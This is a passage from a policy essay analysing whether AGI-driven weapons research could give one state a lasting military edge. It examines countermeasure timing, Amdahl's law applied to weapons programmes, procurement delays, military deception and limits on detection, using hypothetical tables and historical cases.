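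A stream of new weapons might also make it harder for crews to stay skilled. In another simulation, the Americans kept all their advantages and the Iraqis made both mistakes, but the American formation was strung out, as a poorly trained unit's might be. American losses rose from 2 vehicles to more than 25. Human crews who received a new weapon every few months would have little time to practise with it, although AI-operated weapons might avoid this problem.

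These simulations cover a single battle and cannot show what a larger technological gap would do. The Gulf War is still a better guide to a war against a badly trained army than to one between the United States and China, the rivals Aschenbrenner has most in mind. Biddle expected new technology to change little in wars between equally skilled armies.

The aftermath in Iraq also gives reason to doubt the last step of the argument, that a military gap leads to victory. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after 1991. The United States conquered the country in 2003 but could not impose the government it wanted, and Weisiger points out that this was not for lack of military capacity. A state that only wanted to destroy an army or seize an island would face less of this difficulty than one that wanted to govern a hostile population.

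### One weapon with no known counter

Faster research could give the leading side a military advantage in three ways. That side could invent one weapon that nobody can counter, produce a stream of weapons that its rival counters too late, or outproduce its rival. Skeptics who object that countermeasures always appear have to show something different in each case. For a single weapon, they have to show that a countermeasure exists. For a stream of weapons, they also have to show that countermeasures arrive in time, and for greater production, that countermeasures are cheap.

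Hendrycks and colleagues list several weapons that could each be decisive on its own, including a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, sensors that make the ocean transparent, and devices that disable electronics with a burst of energy. Skeptics can often weaken the case for a particular weapon. For example, Weisiger notes that AGI would have no reliable way to reach computers cut off from outside networks.

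But skeptics cannot show that the list is complete, and Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly allow for unforeseen weapons. Aschenbrenner expects new weapons of mass destruction with a thousand times the destructive power of existing ones. Nuclear explosives have existed for decades without a good defence against them, and the countermeasure objection does not apply to weapons of that kind. The lagging side would have to deter the use of such a weapon, build its own version or prevent the leading side from finishing it.

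Pimpale suggests that AI would probably reach technologies people already foresee before unforeseen ones, because the foreseen ones should be easier. The lagging side might then have some warning. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one, but this warning did not lead to a defence.

### A stream of weapons countered too late

This version of the argument assumes that the lagging side will find countermeasures, and depends on how many weapons remain uncountered at any one time. If each new weapon needs its own countermeasure and the lagging side can work on several at once, the average number of uncountered weapons is the response time divided by the interval between new weapons. With a response time of 12 months, the lagging side faces an average of one uncountered weapon if a new one arrives every 12 months, and four if a new one arrives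 every 3 months.

Four uncountered weapons could be much more than four times as bad as one. In Biddle's simulations, correcting one of two mistakes barely helped against the fully equipped Americans. Similarly, an army that had countered three weapons out of four might still lose to the fourth. But defences that work against many weapons reduce the number left uncountered. If existing nets, shelters and dispersal already stop half of the new weapons, the average falls from four to two.

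The leading side also has to field each weapon. If it replaces a design every three months but needs a year to equip its units, most of its designs will never reach the front in useful numbers. A laboratory's output alone is therefore a poor measure of how often the enemy will face something new.

Skeptics can refute this version of the argument only by showing that new countermeasures arrive soon enough or that old ones keep working. Ukraine's layered defences are some evidence that they can. Allied radar in the Bay of Biscay is evidence against the skeptics, because a series of temporary advantages helped defeat the U-boats. The leading side might need only one such advantage, since a short window of vulnerability can be enough for an attacker who is ready to use it, as in France in 1940.

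### Sheer volume of production

A state could also win with weapons its rival fully understands, by making far more of them. Using 2017 US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another, Binder estimates that an economy in which robots did all the work could double its physical output about once a year. The calculation assumes no new science and no superintelligence. At that rate, a side with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival.

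This advantage depends heavily on the growth rate. Binder estimates that if the machines' owners reinvested only half of the output, production would double every 20 months. A side with a two-year head start would then produce about 2.3 times as much as its rival. Aschenbrenner considers growth of tens of percent a year plausible. At 30 percent, the side with the same head start would produce only 1.7 times as much.

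This route would probably open later than the other two. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, because the economy would start with few robots and few machines for making them. Davidson and Hadshar likewise expect rapid industrial growth to start later than rapid AI progress and to be slower (*The Industrial Explosion*, 2025).

However, the leading side may not need a sudden jump in AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) modelled two competing economies and found that using AI widely and reinvesting the gains could make an early lead grow, even if AI did not speed up its own development. Under other assumptions, the follower caught up. A country could also pull ahead without attacking anyone, as Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explains, so its rivals might struggle to agree on when to respond.

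Countermeasures can offset greater production only if they are cheap enough. Suppose the leading side spends four times as much on weapons as the lagging side can spend on countermeasures. The lagging side can offset all that spending only if its countermeasures cost 25 cents or less for each dollar of weapons they counter. Ukraine's imitation howitzers would easily meet that standard if every one drew an attack drone, but probably not if only one in ten did. Patriot interceptors cost more than the drones they would destroy, so they could not offset the spending even if the two sides had equal budgets.

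Weisiger argues that an AGI-equipped army would be limited mainly by how fast it could replace lost machines. That limit would also matter less to a state with automated factories. Making drones in large numbers does not require AGI, however. Ukraine makes about eight million a year with an economy that Lacey puts at 1/125 the size of America's. At the same rate per dollar of output, the United States could make a billion a year. China could also make enormous numbers, so AGI would give one country an advantage in volume only if it let that country's economy grow well beyond the other's.

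## What limits the speed of weapons research

A weapon has to pass through stages slower than research before it can affect a war, though arguments for a lasting AGI advantage usually start from faster research. Designers choose an approach and work out the details, testers find out whether the weapon works, factories make it in quantity, and troops learn to use and repair it. How much AI could shorten this process depends on how much of the time goes into thinking.

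### How long weapons take now

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the Pentagon's most expensive programmes for Congress every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the expected time from a major programme's start to its first usable delivery at just over 12 years. By then, some units normally have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. The figure therefore includes some work from all four stages, but not the years needed to equip the rest of the force. The 43 programmes that had already delivered took 11 years on average.

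The 12-year figure leaves out six programmes that have no new delivery date, and failed programmes never deliver. The Army recently terminated its M-10 Booker armoured vehicle after more than seven years of development. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

A single stage can also take years. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and was due to finish in 2031, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). GAO reports that the submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted date. Even modest changes to an existing nuclear warhead typically take a decade, according to Generous, Cook and Pruet.

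Much of this delay is avoidable. GAO blames requirements that officials fix years in advance and programmes that start before their technology is ready. Of 40 programmes that entered a five-year fast track between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which entered with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. In a separate report, GAO describes programmes structured to "fail slow", in which officials keep funding efforts that have stagnated.

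Twelve years is therefore a poor estimate of the shortest possible time. Both armies in Ukraine modify their drones within months, though a drone is much simpler than a submarine. A state that reformed its procurement rules could save years without any AI.

### What AI could do at each stage

Research and design involve the most thinking, so AI could help most there. It could write software, design circuits and keep large teams informed of one another's work. It could also connect ideas from distant fields. Generous and colleagues cite a study of materials innovations, which found that discovery slows by more than 50 percent on average when several intermediaries stand between the people who hold the necessary ideas. Pimpale notes that engineers with security clearances are in short supply, and argues that a government would need to clear an AI only once.

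In testing, AI could choose the most informative experiments and analyse the results quickly, but it couldn't make a rocket motor burn faster or learn in a week how a seal behaves after a year in salt water.

AI could help factories plan production, program machines and spot defects. Space Daily's *At a 140,000-square-foot plant in Long Beach* (2026) describes a Californian plant that uses AI agents and makes circuit boards for spacecraft and defence systems in weeks instead of years. This is one plant's account of one component. Faster boards shorten a weapons programme only if the boards were delaying it. If the boards used to take two years and the engine still takes five, faster boards won't make the first delivery earlier.

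Fielding a new weapon depends on people. AI could write manuals and run training simulators, but crews would still need practice, and commanders would have to decide what the weapon was for. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared a force that cannot assimilate it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

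### Amdahl's law

When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit the total gain. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that once AI was writing most of the company's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

If research takes a share p of a programme's time and AI makes the research s times as fast, the programme takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time. Suppose a weapon needs 36 months of research and 24 months of other work, so p is 0.6. Research that runs ten times as fast takes 3.6 months, which cuts the programme from 60 months to 27.6. Even if the research took no time, the programme would still take 24 months.

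The table divides those 24 months into 9 for testing, 9 for production and 6 for fielding, and shows what would happen if the other stages sped up too. All the durations are hypothetical.

| Assumption | Research | Testing | Production | Fielding | Total months | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 36 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 60 | 1.0× |
| Research 10 times as fast | 3.6 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 27.6 | 2.2× |
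| Research infinitely fast | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 24 | 2.5× |
| Research 10 times, testing 3 times as fast | 3.6 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 21.6 | 2.8× |
| As above, with production 3 times as fast | 3.6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15.6 | 3.8× |
| As above, with fielding twice as fast | 3.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12.6 | 4.8× |

Once research is ten times as fast, making it instantaneous would save only another 3.6 months. Shortening the other stages by 15 percent would save the same amount of time. A leading side that already has excellent AI might therefore gain more from a new test range than from a better model.

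The time saved by faster research depends heavily on how much of a programme is spent on research. If research took 54 months of a 60-month programme, infinitely fast research would cut the programme to 6 months, but if it took only 18, the programme would still need 42. To make a whole programme run ten times as fast, AI has to speed up stages that make up at least nine tenths of the programme's original length.

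The stages also affect one another, which the simple formula leaves out. A failed test sends engineers back to the design, and a part that is hard to make can hold up a factory for months. If AI produced designs with fewer mistakes, testing and production would take less time even if no test or machine ran faster.

### Mathematics and AI research

The fastest recent progress has come in work that needs no physical experiments. On 5 September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the proof took the agents about 88 hours, and that converting it into a form a computer could check and then checking it took another 17.

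Some groups of agents tried to prove that the equations never break down, while others tried to prove that they can. About 100 agents solved a related problem in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then reassigned agents from other problems to build on that solution. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is very small for a weapons programme.

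A weapons laboratory could use the same method for problems whose answers are easy to check. Generous and colleagues suggest code-breaking and the design of shaped charges, which are explosives that focus their blast. They estimate that a team of six experts might spend a year and about a million dollars on one promising new idea for factoring large numbers, a way to break some codes. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if each AI attempt were far less likely to succeed than the experts' idea, the search could be worth the money. A shaped charge that works in a computer simulation would still need to be tested by detonating it.

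AI research is a harder test, because researchers must wait for computers to run their experiments. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 percent earlier in the year, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. None of that work was fully autonomous, and the estimate doesn't measure how quickly the work gets done.

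Anthropic's measures of how much AI speeds up work vary widely. On one standard task, its best model in April 2026 made a small AI training program run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

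AI has sped up research as a whole much less than it has sped up some individual tasks. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Amdahl's law predicts this kind of gap.

Researchers disagree about how much faster people would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that they would have to do their part about five times as fast. Anthropic thinks doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it has observed. If even AI companies are unsure how much their own research would speed up when people work faster, outsiders should be cautious about predicting the effect on missile development.

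### Materials and defence engineering

There is less evidence from the physical sciences. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues thought the case that AI would substantially advance science was getting stronger, but they found "very few measurements" of AI's effect on it. Their example of undersea sensing that improves ten times as fast is an illustration that isn't based on data.

Some measurements exist for individual steps. Generous and colleagues report that an AI weather model ran 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, and calculate that better computer hardware alone would not have achieved this until 2045. They consider weather simulations representative of the complex simulations used to develop modern weapons.

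They also cite the discovery of nearly 400,000 new stable compounds. Researchers using older methods had been finding about 2,500 a year, so the same number would have taken them 160 years. But these discoveries are mostly computer predictions that a compound would be stable. Chemists still have to make a sample, find out whether it is useful and learn to produce it cheaply. If laboratories could make and test 2,500 compounds a year, working through the list would also take 160 years, although AI could help them start with the best candidates.

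GAO's figures don't yet show faster weapons development, since the average expected time to first delivery rose again this year. This is weak evidence against AI speeding it up, because most of the programmes in the average began long before AI could do much engineering. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues, who work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. They warn against taking comfort from this, because a rival that made such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret.

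### Simulation in place of tests

Proponents can reply that AI would reduce the need for physical tests. The Pentagon has already begun moving from paper designs to computer models, a change it calls digital engineering (WTOP, *America 250*, 2026). A more ambitious version is the digital twin, a virtual copy of a weapon that engineers keep updating with data from the real one. GAO found that few major programmes had built a digital twin that fully met its standards, or had tested a complete digital prototype, so the Pentagon has plenty of room to improve.

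In the table, simulation could cut testing from 9 months to 3 if it caught the faults that would otherwise require two more rounds of trials. This is plausible for a new version of a familiar missile, because engineers can check the simulation against records of earlier flights. A weapon based on unfamiliar physics would have no such records. Simulation is therefore least reliable for the most novel weapons, which an enemy is also least likely to be ready for.

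AI could also make a bad model harder to recognise. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Pruet and colleagues quote, warn that AI might improve the predictions made from incorrect theories and so encourage researchers to keep using those theories longer.

Nuclear weapons provide a partial test of the reply. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and came to rely heavily on simulation, yet modest changes to warheads still take about a decade. Some of that time is due to production and official caution, and better simulations alone wouldn't remove that part.

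An enemy's behaviour is also difficult to simulate. Eight Ukrainian firms thought their interceptors were ready for Russia's jet drones, but found in combat that they were not. AI could search through thousands of possible enemy tactics before a weapon reached the front, and such a search would probably have caught some of those failures. But it would miss any tactic that depended on a Russian capability nobody in Ukraine knew about.

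### Automated factories

Another reply is that AGI would eventually run robots as well as laboratories, so production would speed up too. Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year partly supports this. But higher output doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for the first weapon. A shipyard ten times as large could build ten submarines at once, but each might still take years, because workers have to finish some parts of the hull before they can start others.

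Flexible factories would help more with a new weapon. If robots and 3D printers could switch from one missile to another by loading new instructions, a state would no longer need to build special tools for each design. Cutting production from 9 months to 3, as in the table, might then be realistic for small weapons. But the state would first have to build the robots, and Anthropic says that even AI that could improve itself would not immediately change industrial production.

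AI could speed up production sooner by designing weapons around parts that factories already make. US start-ups are doing this without AGI. They build weapons with chips from the car industry and pipes from fracking, according to *Defense startups raid auto and fracking sectors for parts to speed weapons output* (Stone, 2026). A capable AI could search every industrial supplier's catalogue for substitutes, which would save the most time on weapons that don't need special materials.

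### Software upgrades

Proponents' best reply is that weapons already in service can be updated with new software, which needs no factory and which troops can install in hours. Ukraine's improved radio software spread this way. If AI cut the programming from months to days, most of the delay could disappear.

Suppose an upgrade takes 6 months of programming, 1 month of testing and half a month to install. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the total falls from 7.5 months to 2.1, making the whole process about 3.6 times as fast. Almost half of the remaining time is testing. A commander could skip some of it, but a mistake in an update can disable every weapon that receives it, and hurried updates can introduce flaws that an enemy can exploit.

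Software projects can also be slow for organisational reasons. The GPS control system that took 13 years was largely a software project, and GAO found in 2019 that problems were accumulating because its managers were not using feedback from operators. Better programmers, human or AI, would not have fixed that on their own.

Hardware limits what a software upgrade can do. New guidance software might help a Ukrainian interceptor predict where a drone will turn, but it can't make the interceptor catch a faster jet flying away from it. Upgrades matter most for jamming, navigation and recognising targets, where a change of frequency or a better way to spot decoys can make a weapon effective again. Armies that want to benefit from fast software research therefore have to buy hardware with spare computing power and adaptable radios before they know what the software will need.

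### Parallel programmes and the interval between weapons

Amdahl's law limits how quickly one programme can finish, but a state can run many programmes at once. If it starts them at regular intervals and they all succeed, the time between new weapons is the duration of one programme divided by the number under way.

| Programmes under way | Duration of each | Interval between new weapons |
|---|---|---|
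| 5 | 60 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 27.6 months | 5.5 months |
| 20 | 60 months | 3 months |
| 20 | 27.6 months | 1.4 months |

By running overlapping programmes, a state could field a new weapon every three months even if each one took five years to develop. AI would make this easier by letting the same number of engineers work on more designs. Skeptics who point only to how long weapons programmes take have not answered this argument.

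The Pentagon already has a short interval by this measure. Of the 75 major programmes GAO covers, as many as 32 had not yet made a first delivery. If all 32 took 149 months, GAO's expected average for programmes yet to deliver, and finished at even intervals, a new system would enter service about every five months. But a short interval threatens a rival only if the new weapons require new countermeasures. The portfolio includes a training aircraft and a replacement for the president's plane, and many of its weapons are improved versions of types that rivals know well.

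Parallel programmes also compete for the same facilities. If each weapon needs nine months on a test range and the country has three suitable ranges, it can finish testing an average of at most four weapons a year, however many designs the AI produces. A government can buy more ranges, so this limit is easier to relax than the time a single test takes. But a new range needs land, instruments and staff, whereas OpenAI could add agents by shifting computing power from other problems. The Pentagon's 104 most expensive programmes already have planned costs of more than $2.4 trillion in total. Running several times as many would be affordable only if AI also made each one much cheaper.

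Some progress has to happen in sequence. Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a century of military progress takes a decade, includes supersonic fighters followed by stealth aircraft. Where engineers need to fly one generation before they can design the next, they can speed up progress only by shortening each programme, not by running more at once.

The length of each programme also matters when an enemy finds an unexpected countermeasure. Suppose the leading side has 20 programmes under way, each taking 27.6 months, and fields something new about every six weeks. If its rival defeats an important weapon, a new programme to replace it will still take more than two years. The leading side can recover sooner if a software update is enough, or if a weapon already in development happens to avoid the countermeasure.

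## How fast the lagging side could answer

The lagging side also responds in stages. Someone has to notice the new weapon, engineers have to devise a countermeasure, and the armed forces have to field it. AI could speed up the engineering a great deal but hardly speed up delivery, so its effect on the response time depends on which stage causes most of the delay.

Past delays have come at every stage of the response. The German submarine command spent about 7 months without knowing what its new receiver had to detect, British engineers were slow to develop radar for night fighters, and Ukraine took more than a year to make enough fibre-optic drones. Faster research would have helped the British most and the Ukrainian troops in Kursk least.

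### Noticing

How much warning the lagging side gets depends on what the leading side builds. Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that rivals can see ocean sensors or a missile shield under construction but may not notice better software for analyzing intelligence a state already collects. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably gathers more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest, and a program that analyzed all of them might greatly reduce the area where a missile truck could be hiding.

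A new missile or aircraft would probably fall between these extremes. Its test flights and production line would be hard to hide completely, but outsiders could still misjudge its purpose, as American analysts did with the Soviet network near Tallinn.

A lagging side with fairly good AI could find some of its weaknesses without spying on anyone. For example, it could use its AI to look for its own missile trucks in satellite images. If the AI found them, the government should assume that its rival's AI could too. But this test would miss any weakness that only the rival's better AI could find.

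AI could also connect clues that people overlook. A program reading both Luftwaffe and submarine command reports might have recognised in days, rather than seven months, that the radar from the Rotterdam bomber was the kind the Allies were using to find U-boats. But the two services would first have had to agree to share their reports.

The leading side may sometimes choose to reveal a weapon. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* describes how China and Russia selectively disclose advanced capabilities to gain an advantage and make rivals reassess the military balance. To win concessions without a war, a state has to convince its rival that the weapon is real, and the rival can then start working on a countermeasure. This reason for disclosure doesn't apply if the state is planning a surprise attack.

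Deception can make the lagging side slower to notice a new weapon. Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that US officials think the information environment is already much less transparent than it used to be and that AI will make it worse. The leading side could hide real tests or fake evidence of a weapon that doesn't exist. In 1943, a single prisoner's lie helped mislead the German submarine command. Large amounts of convincing false evidence could have a lagging side's engineers working on many imaginary problems at once.

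### Preparing before the weapon exists

General countermeasures that the lagging side prepared in advance, such as aircraft shelters, can cut its response time to zero, because it doesn't have to notice a weapon that they already stop.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States develop capabilities to counter an adversary's rapidly evolving AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI development takes. Their strategy doesn't depend on winning the race to AGI or slowing it. A RAND newsletter makes a similar case for passive defences, which can disrupt an enemy's "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Many precision weapons rely on the same steps, so a defence that disrupts one step may work against weapons that nobody has designed yet.

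However, planners can prepare only for weaknesses they can imagine. A government might spend heavily on shelters for its aircraft and then face a weapon that disables their electronics. Preparation therefore helps more against better versions of familiar weapons than against the unforeseen weapons that Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner have in mind.

### Copying and spoiling

Copying is easier than inventing because the copyist already knows that the idea works and can skip most of the failed attempts. AI itself may be unusually easy to copy. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that adversaries can learn from the publicly released models behind the Pentagon's systems without breaking into the systems themselves. In distillation, developers ask a strong model many questions and train their own model on its answers. The lagging side could then devise countermeasures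 with AI closer in capability to its rival's.

But distillation needs access to the model's answers. If a government used a secret model for weapons research, its rivals couldn't query it, and a rival that copied an older public model would still be behind. A rival that obtained a weapon design would also still have to do the work of building it, as the Soviet Union found with its stolen atomic bomb design.

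Spoiling can require even less technology than copying. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes arriving at a command post in Pokrovsk, eastern Ukraine, in January 2025. The Russians were listening, so the first task that night was to make a fake radio call, which required only a radio and a plausible script.

The more a state relies on AI to interpret its data, the more its rivals can gain by corrupting that data. Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, sees this as a possible military strategy in its own right. For example, Winter-Levy suggests that a state could add misleading disturbances to its missile tests when it expects a rival to be watching. Missile defences trained on those observations might perform badly against real warheads. The state wouldn't need to know how the rival's software worked. But it couldn't check whether the trick had succeeded,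 so it might rely on a weakness that the rival had already found and fixed.

### Geist on deception

Edward Geist, a policy researcher at RAND, thinks AI will add to the advantages of the side that hides. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that this is partly because the hiding side has better data. An army can record exactly how its own vehicles look, move and transmit, while the enemy has to work from incomplete and noisy observations, some of which the army may have planted.

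A generative adversarial network, which trains two programs against each other, could exploit this difference. The generator produces fakes, such as the radar signature of a missile battery that isn't there, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real examples. Each program learns from the other's results, so the fakes become more convincing.

The same technique can produce an image that resembles an ordinary room at first glance but contains no object anyone can name. Geist and Blumenthal wonder whether an army could do this to a battlefield with decoys, false radio traffic and strategically placed real equipment. Enemy analysts would be unable to make sense of the scene at all, rather than just mistaking a decoy for a launcher. Software for detecting fakes might not help much, since it needs genuine examples for comparison, and the army could add artificial flaws to its real transmissions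 to make them look fake too.

Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner of military deception a "fog of war machine". They think poor organisation is a major reason deception does not already dominate warfare. Even the British planners who misled Germany about the Normandy landings worked "much in the manner of college students perpetrating a hoax". Commanders have also hesitated to commit troops and equipment to a trick that is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it.

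Geist and Blumenthal's argument is weaker when the two sides' AI is far apart. A generator learns to fool the discriminator it trains against. If the lagging side has only a mediocre discriminator, the leading side's software may detect its fakes, and the lagging side might not find out until the missiles arrive. Deception also can't protect a force from the attacks that reach it. The leading side can use a fog of war machine to conceal its own attack, and Geist and Blumenthal accept that better deception will sometimes favour the attacker.

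### Limits on detection

Geist also argues that some detection problems will stay intractable even for superintelligent AI. An attacker that combines data from several sensors has to work out which reports refer to the same object. If three sensors each report 10 objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports, and with 20 objects each, there are about 6 × 10³⁶.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, an account of a RAND report Geist co-wrote, describes this kind of problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method always finds the exact best answer quickly as the problem grows. More computing power helps, but a few more objects can use up the gain.

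NP-hardness is weaker protection than it sounds, because it concerns exact answers to the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through hundreds of addresses is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies routinely plan good routes. A tracking program can likewise ignore most combinations, since a truck can't be in two towns 50 kilometres apart within the same minute. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's claim on the podcast and doubts he would go that far.

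An enemy, however, can deliberately create cases that approximations handle badly, which delivery customers have no reason to do. Geist and Blumenthal point out that the approximations used to make the problem manageable will sometimes give wrong answers, and that a fog of war machine could search for situations in which they do. A nearly right answer isn't good enough for an attacker who has to find every launcher.

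Geist has a better argument about missing information. In a review of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) reports that Geist traces the limits of surveillance to the problem of reasoning under uncertainty. In the earlier example of 10 launchers among 90 decoys, if the decoys look exactly like launchers to every sensor, an object the attacker picks at random has a 10 percent chance of being a launcher. A more intelligent attacker can't improve on that chance, because nothing in the data distinguishes launchers from decoys.

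Real decoys are rarely that good. Suppose a sensor gives a suspicious reading four times as often for a launcher as for a decoy. One suspicious reading raises the chance that the object is a launcher from 10 percent to 31 percent. Suspicious readings from three such sensors raise it to 88 percent, provided the sensors' errors are independent. A more capable AI could find faint differences that earlier software missed, so the lagging side can't assume that its current decoys will keep working.

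The hider can try to fool all three sensors together with a decoy that has the right shape, temperature and radio signals. If this works, the attacker learns little from the second and third readings. But the hider has to know what the attacker can measure. If the leading side invents a sensor that detects something nobody has thought to imitate, every existing decoy may fail at once.

### RAND's study of hiding and finding

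Geist and six colleagues wrote *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which RAND published in January 2026 (Heitzenrater, Frelinger et al., 2026). They call it a preliminary assessment. It covers the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and cyber attack and cyber defence.

ScienceBlog reports that the team expects the fog of war to persist and perhaps worsen. AI could direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. It could also reveal some real forces when doing so would add to the confusion. The team wants the US military to invest seriously in deception instead of treating it as an afterthought.

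The study assumes that the opponents are nearly equal, most clearly when it compares quality with quantity. Germany's Me 262 jet fighter of 1945 was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51, and the study suggests that this is probably about the largest advantage in quality a state could get over a sophisticated peer. It then applies Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. A force of 300 aircraft with a ninefold advantage has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. A force of 950 cheaper, ordinary aircraft has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so it wins.

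If AGI gave the better aircraft a hundredfold advantage instead, the other side would need more than 3,000 aircraft to beat them. The study's case for large numbers of cheap weapons therefore depends on the gap in quality staying modest.

The study's finding about hiding may survive a larger gap, since a clever hider could keep a much better-resourced finder guessing, according to ScienceBlog. But hiding from a finder with a bigger budget for familiar sensors is a different problem from hiding from one with sensors the hider doesn't know exist. The study is good evidence that AI wouldn't automatically end concealment between two states with similar technology, but weaker evidence about a state whose AI was years ahead.

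### Fielding

The lagging side might respond quickly without equal AI, partly because nets, decoys and new habits reach troops sooner than a new missile would. Winter-Levy adds that the attacker's institutions are slow too. Even if technology changed overnight, a government would still have to test it and rewrite its doctrine. Before attacking a nuclear power, it would also have to rehearse thousands of steps with no room for error, many more than a defender would have to rehearse to protect a few mobile launchers.

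The quick responses in Ukraine and in the Second World War came from countries already at war, with factories running and soldiers demanding solutions. A peacetime defence ministry might take a year to approve a contract. The slow buyer in SCSP's prediction could be the lagging side. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team thinks the advantage may go to the side that reorganises best rather than the one with the cleverest algorithm.

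A surprise attack might leave no time to field new countermeasures, in which case only those already in place would help. Pimpale notes that missiles from submarines near a country's coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while its leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response.

### A simple model

Let R be the response time and T the interval between new weapons. If every weapon needs its own countermeasure, the leading side holds an uncountered weapon for a fraction R/T of the time, or all of the time if R is at least as long as T.

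In the earlier example, a weapons programme took 60 months without AI and 27.6 months when AI made its research ten times as fast. Suppose the leading side runs these programmes one after another, so T is the length of one programme. The lagging side needs 6 months to notice each weapon, 12 to devise a countermeasure and 12 to field it, so R is 30 months. All these durations are hypothetical.

| Situation | T (months) | R (months) | Share of time with an uncountered weapon |
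|---|---|---|---|
| No AI on either side | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Leading side's research 10 times as fast | 27.6 | 30 | 100% |
| As above, and devising takes 4 months | 27.6 | 22 | 80% |
| As above, but devising takes no time | 27.6 | 18 | 65% |
| Devising takes 4 months, and the weapon takes 18 months to notice | 27.6 | 34 | 100% |
| Devising takes 4 months, and the lagging side notices when production starts | 27.6 | 1 | 4% |

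AI that cuts devising from 12 months to 4 improves the lagging side's position, but leaves it worse off than before either side had AI. If AI made devising ten times as fast, as it did research, R would be 19.2 months and the share would be 70 percent, so the lagging side would still be worse off. Research made up 60 percent of the weapons programme, while devising made up only 40 percent of the response, so by Amdahl's law the same speedup shortens the leading side's work by a larger proportion. If the countermeasure were mostly software, equal AI could favour the lagging side instead.

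Early warning helps the lagging side much more than devising countermeasures faster. In the last row, the lagging side sees production begin 15 months before the weapon enters service. It spends 4 months devising a countermeasure and 12 fielding it, so it finishes one month late. Even if devising still took 12 months, the lagging side would be exposed only a third of the time with this warning. Winter-Levy's distinction between visible construction and invisible software may therefore matter more than the exact quality of the lagging side's AI.

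The leading side could also run several programmes at once. With five, a new weapon would arrive about every 5.5 months, and a rival with a 22-month response time would face four uncountered weapons at a time, on average. But if the rival's existing defences stopped four in five of the new weapons, only one weapon every 27.6 months would need a new countermeasure. The share of time the rival faced an uncountered weapon would then return to 80 percent.

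### What the model leaves out

The model's main limitation is that it doesn't show whether a window of vulnerability is long enough, or the weapon strong enough, for the leading side to win. With an interval of 60 months and a response time of 30, each window lasts 30 months. With an interval of 4 months and a response time of 2, each lasts two months. The lagging side is vulnerable 50 percent of the time in both cases, but a six-month campaign fits only within the longer window.

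The German conquest of France in 1940 would fit into either, while the United States did not defeat the Soviet Union during its four-year atomic monopoly. The size of an advantage matters as much as how long it lasts. Fibre-optic drones helped Russia retake Kursk before Ukraine caught up, but did not win it the war. A state could always have some weapon its enemy had not yet countered and still gain little if each one only made its artillery slightly more accurate.

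The leading side also has to know that its enemy can't yet stop the new weapon. Even without a countermeasure, the lagging side may be able to make the leading side doubt that the weapon will work. If the lagging side has nuclear weapons, that doubt could be enough to prevent a war.

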